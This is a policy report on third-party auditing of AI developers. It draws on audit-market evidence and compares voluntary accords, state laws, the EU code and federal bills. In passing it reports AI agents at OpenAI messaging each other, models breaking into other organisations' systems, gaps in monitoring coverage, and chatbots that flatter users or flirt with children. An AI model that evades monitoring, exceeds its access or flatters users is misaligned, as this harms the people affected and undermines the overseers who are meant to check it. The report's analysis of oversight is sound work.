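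Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more pollution when the factory had not chosen them, so the result can't be due to the trial attracting firms that were already more honest.

The factories then cleaned up, at least a little. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the behaviour of the regulator, which threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just over it. The estimated effect depends partly on a few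 extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest, though they warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict probably affects AI auditors too, since they also need to earn a living, and the trial found a large change in what the same audit firms reported.

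AI audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits in many other ways. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second laboratory can repeat it. Some AI tests are similar, and another tester could rerun the 200 requests to the homework chatbot and count the full solutions. But nobody can check in ten days whether METR was right that a model probably can't automate AI research. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year, while only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

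The fall in pollution depended on a regulator with a record of punishing the worst offenders. Without the threat of a prompt penalty, a company can reject a frank auditor's recommendations, as X did after FTI's critical audit.

Some AI assessors also need access from developers more than they need money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it received free tokens (the units in which developers charge for use of a model), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, took no pay for a pilot audit at Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies. Refusing money removes one pressure on assessors, but the developer can still decide not to invite them back.

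Concern for their reputation also gives auditors a reason to be strict, since an auditor known for lenient reports is less valuable to everyone. Duflo and colleagues accept that this works better in markets with few auditors, where each has a reputation to protect. They add that recent American history suggests that even there it is not enough without a regulator.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

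In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement over charges that Facebook had misled its users about privacy. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, The Guardian had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher's personality quiz had collected the data from people who took it and from their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

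PwC may have gone easy on a client, but the assessment's design alone could explain the result. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments could rest largely on what a company's managers asserted, and that people were wrong to think of them as audits. The quiz had also gathered most of its data before the period PwC assessed, when Facebook still let apps collect information about users' friends. An assessor checking whether Facebook followed its own controls could easily have missed the harm those controls had allowed.

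PwC did find an important problem earlier, in 2013. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's assessment that year had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether its partners, including phone makers, followed its rules on users' data. The FTC had the full assessment, but the finding was blacked out in the public version, and users did not learn of it for five years.

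In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order with tighter rules for assessors. They must gather their own facts and run their own tests, and may not rely primarily on management's word. The FTC can also remove them. Facebook still hires and pays the assessor, so the order mostly addresses how thorough the assessments are.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, though either may pay for the audit. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity, but the law does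 not define a failing result.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

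In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the rules. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but it had received only two in about two years, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

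The Comptroller had in effect done what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, repeating someone else's check to see whether it was any good. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the city's law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The rule on auditors' independence was fairly strict, but it didn't affect employers who decided they didn't need an audit. Similarly, each year roughly three in ten factories in the Gujarat trial submitted no audit.

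### Should auditors have a desk inside the company?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and to let outsiders confirm that they were being careful (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors.

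Krywko reports that the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

The argument for embedding auditors at the developer is that short visits miss things. On their third visit to OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research changed their view of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor working there in June might have heard about the message board in casual conversation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every use.

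Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thought that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the contract said.

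In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with ties as close as some of these would probably have to withdraw.

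The comparison with banks is the weakest part of Amodei's case. A bank does not choose its government supervisors and cannot dismiss them. Even so, a 2009 review that finance professor David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

The first results from Anthropic are mixed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between 12 August and 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They were willing to disagree publicly with the wording of Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and listed a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of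 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

An embedded evaluator should catch this kind of gap, and a completely captured one would have let it pass. But eleven weeks gives evaluators little time to grow close to the developer's staff, and outsiders can't see which criticisms METR might have softened.

Edwards's prediction about redaction has held up well. Anthropic hid most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers. That is a commercial reason, although a company that wants to slow the whole field can also call it a safety reason. METR had secured the right to say whether a finding depended on redacted material, but it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

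In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting both auditing and embedded evaluators into law. That would answer one of SE Gyges's complaints, that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

### Remedies for the conflict of interest

Several popular remedies, including certification and the threat of being struck off, already applied to the ordinary auditors in Gujarat and did not keep them honest. Accreditation and penalties alone would probably not keep AI auditors honest either.

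| Remedy | What it could fix | What it leaves unfixed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or neutral assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Too few qualified auditors, control over access | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing the fee | Fear of losing access | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Repeat checks of the auditor | Invented or careless results | Matters of judgement | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package, exposed weak enforcement in New York |
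| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors | Pressure from the client | Not enough alone in Gujarat |
| Liability for auditors | Carelessness that a court can prove | Faults outside the agreed scope | Threat of being struck off failed in Gujarat |
| Right to publish | Buried reports | Redacted evidence | Partial success at Anthropic |

The proposal closest to the Gujarat package is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It asks for a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, oversee their firms and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would fund it through fees. According to The Decoder, the AI developer Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators in its policy framework, to stop "evaluator shopping".

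Neutral assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. If only three groups can properly test a model's help with biological weapons, and the developer has already hired two of them to improve its safeguards, the clearinghouse has only one left to assign. A newly assigned auditor also has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that takes time, which would suit AI but would also give the developer more time to capture the auditor.

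The clearinghouse must also stay neutral. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A hostile administration might then pressure whoever assigns the auditors, much as Londoño feared it would use security reviews against companies it was fighting.

The researchers in Gujarat raised the pool of money themselves, so the trial does not show whether companies would willingly pay into one. If the fee were optional, the developers with the most to hide could stay out, though customers or insurers might push them to join by refusing to deal with unaudited companies. A compulsory fee would be simpler, but Congress would have to pass a law to impose it.

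Accreditation is still worth having, if only to keep out firms that can't do the work. For now, it is hard to decide what accreditation should require, because AI has no settled standard for a rigorous audit. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role. Few existing groups could meet that test, so a clearinghouse that adopted it would have very few auditors to assign.

If people harmed by a product could sue a negligent auditor, the auditor would have a reason to look harder, but also a reason to promise less by narrowing the scope or declining to give an opinion. BDO declined to give an opinion on the duties most relevant to Grok's images, though for a different reason. Some proposals would instead give legal protection to developers that pass an audit. An early version of SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some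 injury lawsuits. Such protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable to the company that buys it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and giving certified developers legal protection seems the most direct way for that to happen.

An auditor's right to publish is most useful for findings that would embarrass the company, such as those about Meta's rules on chatbots and children, and less useful when the supporting evidence is a trade secret. Giving a regulator the unredacted report would help, but only if the regulator acts on it, as PwC's finding about Facebook's partners shows.

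Repeat checks deserve more attention than they seem to get in the debate about AI. A second team could rerun a fifth of an auditor's tests, chosen at random, and re-interview some of the same staff. If the cost rose in proportion, this would add about $200,000 to a million-dollar audit. The second team would learn little about matters of judgement, but it would quickly notice factual errors, such as an inbox that the first team had recorded as staffed when nobody was reading it.

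### Who gains from stricter rules

Many of the people who call for more or deeper audits would get work from them. Apollo Research says near the top of its argument for embedded evaluators that it has taken steps towards becoming one. AVERI endorsed the Illinois law that will require audits of large developers. AVERI takes no cash from those developers, but an auditing institute gains influence when audits become compulsory. An article in Fortune (2026) praises a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it "creates a market" for independent oversight that would attract auditors and eventually insurers.

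The critics also have interests at stake. Chiodo has worked as an auditor, Edwards directs a consultancy, and Toscano was running a company that rates how others handle data when he called for algorithmic audits. Developers can benefit from audits too, because a favourable report from a respected outsider is good advertising, and a fixed cost of a million dollars hurts a small competitor much more than it hurts Google or Anthropic.

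The auditors' arguments can be right even if they stand to gain from them. Apollo wants to work inside OpenAI, but the agents there were leaving each other messages in May regardless, and anyone can check the dates. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether a proper audit takes six months rather than six weeks, and an audit firm's income depends heavily on the answer.

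## What have companies and governments now committed to?

By early December 2026, six American companies had promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois had passed a law that will require audits from 2028. The European Union had a code that calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models before they go on sale. None of these requires an outside audit of the whole product process before a release. In a letter with no legal force of its own, state attorneys general made the demand that best fitted an ordinary failure like ChatGPT's flattery.

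### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

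The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
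2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, because the auditor compares the controls with the company's own intentions. That could be too narrow to catch a weakness like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's cyber tests had no monitoring programs, but an auditor who checked only that the programs worked where they were installed could have written a favourable report. To find the gap, she would also have needed to judge whether OpenAI had installed them in enough places.

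The accord covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never plans to sell. It is less useful for product failures that publicly embarrassed their makers. Gemini's pictures, ChatGPT's flattery and Meta's rules on children fall outside the three areas it names, although the words "areas like" allow companies to add others.

The board committee could help with faults that managers already know about and have accepted. Meta's legal and policy staff had approved the rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, so an auditor who reported only to them might have changed nothing. Under the accord, the auditor's report would also go to directors. This helps only to the extent that the directors are independent, and their independence is limited at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

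The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, but the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories and the White House already differ over how much the accord achieves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

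### Dates for hiring auditors, but not for finishing audits

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

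- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce how it will put its internal controls in place.

Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

This order means a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to comment on the drafts, if the company allowed it. But the board committee may then meet just 31 days after the auditor starts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lightest audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance without a finished outside audit.

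The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the companies promised independent assessments of whether their controls work. Under the December statement, the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which a company could interpret as testing its finished models. An auditor could do that without seeing a release checklist or interviewing anyone who approved a launch.

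Several other terms remain open. The December statement refers to monitoring "critical areas", but 凤凰网 reports that the government and the companies have not fully defined them. Stan notes that the auditors have no set completion date. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline. The published commitments also do not specify how much access auditors get, whether they must report before a release, or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

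The government can apply some pressure informally. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from the task force's leaders that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force formally began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Still, a company that ignored the January deadlines would do so while officials were deciding what to recommend, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows that the White House can affect a release without a new law.

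### Which auditors have the companies hired?

By early December, no company appeared to have named an auditor specifically to meet the accord. Anthropic had the clearest candidates, because it had started hiring outside evaluators before the signing. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. METR and SecureBio also have employee-like access at Anthropic.

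Much of Accenture's announced brief is testing, including red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. But Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to track its decisions about how it builds and deploys its models, and to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. If Accenture's staff do that for a particular launch, their work will be close to a process audit.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, 400 times the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. Anthropic's main shortage is therefore likely to be skilled people and agreed methods. Anthropic wrote that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is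 funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter their users or encourage their delusions. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, and smaller companies such as Character Technologies, whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters. The White House accord does not cover these smaller companies.

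The attorneys general wanted the companies to test for such replies before offering a model to the public, and to commission independent audits. Their letter said outside groups, including academics and civil society organisations, should be able to examine systems before release without fear of retaliation and "publish their findings without prior approval from the company". It asked the companies to commit to its safeguards by 16 January 2026.

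An outside group with this assignment would have brought the test for flattery that OpenAI lacked when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. But the group would also have needed a right to be told about updates that OpenAI did not plan to announce.

The right to publish would have been a large change from common practice, since METR still needed developers' approval to publish its reviews. An unlimited right could cause harm when a finding includes instructions for defeating a safeguard. Publishing findings about flattery carries little of that risk, since few people could do much harm with a transcript of a chatbot praising a bad business plan.

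The attorneys general can sue companies under existing state laws, and they warned that failing to add safeguards might break those laws. Their request therefore carries more weight than one from a campaign group. But their letter creates no new duties, and a court would decide whether a particular company had to do anything they requested.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three states passed laws on outside auditors in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Only the Illinois law requires developers to have an audit. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

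The Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cyber security and internal governance, and to update it every year. From 2028, large developers must also have an annual independent audit. The law sets rules for the auditor's access, record retention and the publication of results. Because the audit covers internal controls as well as compliance with the act, it could examine part of the product process, but mainly where it concerns catastrophic risks.

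The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model, but the developer writes this report itself. If a developer releases a model in October 2028 and is next audited in March 2029, the auditor could discover that the October report was misleading, but customers would already have been using the model for five months. The developer might write its next report more carefully, knowing that someone would check it.

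California has started by setting rules for auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check developers' safety practices and legal compliance. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As Transparency Coalition summarises them, neither law requires a developer to hire one of these auditors.

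The effect of California's ban will depend on what counts as an AI audit. Under a narrow definition, an unregistered firm could do much the same work and call it "evaluation" or "red-teaming", while a broad definition could stop a university team from testing a public chatbot for bias until it had registered. METR, based in Berkeley, does some work that is plainly testing and some that is closer to auditing, so it has good reason to care about the definition.

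Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study how Virginia could license independent auditors and to recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the process goes as planned.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out a way to meet them. Signing the code is optional, but developers must comply with the law either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

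Under that chapter, a developer assesses a model's systemic risks before putting it on the European market. The code names four such risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Both the developer's own staff and qualified, independent outside evaluators must test the model for these risks. The code allows two exceptions. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

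The first exception saves evaluators from repeating their work on every minor update, but it could also exempt changes that matter. For example, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that its flattering version of GPT-4o was no better at helping with weapons than the previous version. An outside evaluation would probably not have helped much anyway, because ordinary flattery is very different from the large-scale manipulation the code is meant to address.

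The developer appoints the evaluators and sends any reports it receives from them to the EU's AI Office, along with its own report on the model. The public may get only a summary. Under the code, developers also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings as long as they follow certain rules, including rules on responsible disclosure. This resembles what the American attorneys general wanted, but it applies after release and covers different risks.

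Signatories promise not to release a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks to be unacceptable. But the AI Act gives the European Commission power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

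The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which addresses the problem the Hugging Face attack exposed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The Schiff and Trahan bills would both rely on independent verification organisations for testing, so they would need the kind of profession that California and Virginia are trying to build.

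### The commitments compared

| Measure | Is the check before release? | What does it cover? | Who picks the auditor? | Are findings published? | Can a finding stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not necessarily | Whether the company's controls on severe risks and unintended access work | The company | Not required | Only if the company decides so |
| Attorneys general's letter | Yes | Flattering or delusional replies | Unclear | Yes, without company approval | Not directly |
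| Illinois SB 315 | No, once a year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and internal controls, mainly for catastrophic risks | Probably the developer | Yes, under rules in the act | Not directly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required | Standards still to come | Probably the client, from a state register | Not settled | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | No audit required | A study of licensing | Not settled | Not settled | No |
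| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | Four systemic risks | The developer | Sometimes, as a summary | Yes, if the developer or the Commission finds the risk unacceptable |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, and before internal use | Government safety standards | The government does the testing | Unclear | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | Advanced models | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear | Advanced models | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

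None of the measures in the table that are already in force would have caught the fault in Gemini's pictures. The accord, the Illinois law and the EU code focus on severe risks, and the attorneys general were worried about a different fault. The June executive order arranges federal testing for up to 30 days before a release, but that testing concerns national security. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) questions this arrangement.

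### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than laws. If the six companies meet their deadline, each will have an auditor within 93 days of signing the accord. Illinois passed its law in 2026 but will not require an audit until 2028, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. A company that released a major update every ten weeks, as happened with GPT-4o, would release seven in those 18 months.

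In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Voluntary arrangements also make it easier to experiment. Anthropic could offer METR more access within weeks, whereas a legislature might need a year to amend a rule that turned out badly. That flexibility is useful while much about auditing is unsettled. As CDT observes, people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise, and it is hard to predict how a system will behave everywhere people use it.

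The main objection to the accord is that companies can stop taking part when an audit becomes inconvenient. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Developers can easily skip a voluntary check, as Anthropic did when it decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the accord was signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If that is right, OpenAI was unwilling to act on a warning, and an auditor it had chosen to hire might have had no more success than its own staff.

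In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a similar promise to the Biden White House. They said they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release, for broader effects on society as well as biological and cyber risks. When Google launched Gemini's image generator about six months later, it may not have broken this promise, because the promise did not specify which products needed outside testing or how thorough it should be. The 2026 accord has the same weakness and, unlike the 2023 promise, is not tied to releases.

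Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a stricter rule on who may audit. Her question is still fair, because the accord calls for an "independent" auditor without giving criteria for judging independence or competence.

### The case for legal requirements

A law can bind companies that would never volunteer for audits, and it can set a minimum standard that they cannot abandon under commercial pressure. It can also make audits comparable by requiring auditors to answer the same questions. Otherwise, the accord's six companies could each hire a different firm to check a different set of controls.

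But compulsory audits have a mixed record. X rejected FTI's recommendations after an audit that EU law required, and few employers published anything under New York City's law on hiring software. Both cases suggest an audit requirement does little unless someone checks compliance and can act on a bad result. The Illinois law could have the same problem if regulators only collect the audits.

The federal bills would give the government power to block a model. This is the strongest way to stop a company that receives a worrying report and wants to launch anyway. But an official who misreads a test could delay a safe and useful product, and an administration could misuse the power.

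Carrying out any of the three bills would also require evaluators, who are in short supply. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would not depend on developers for their income, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of people that Anthropic and Accenture are now spending heavily to hire and train. The other two bills would leave the work to outside organisations, which face the same shortage.

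The voluntary audits could improve later laws if outsiders can learn from them. The six companies could publish the terms of their auditors' contracts, including what the audits cover, what access auditors get and whether they may publish their findings, without revealing trade secrets. Illinois would then have about a year before its first audits to see which terms had let auditors find faults that company staff had missed.
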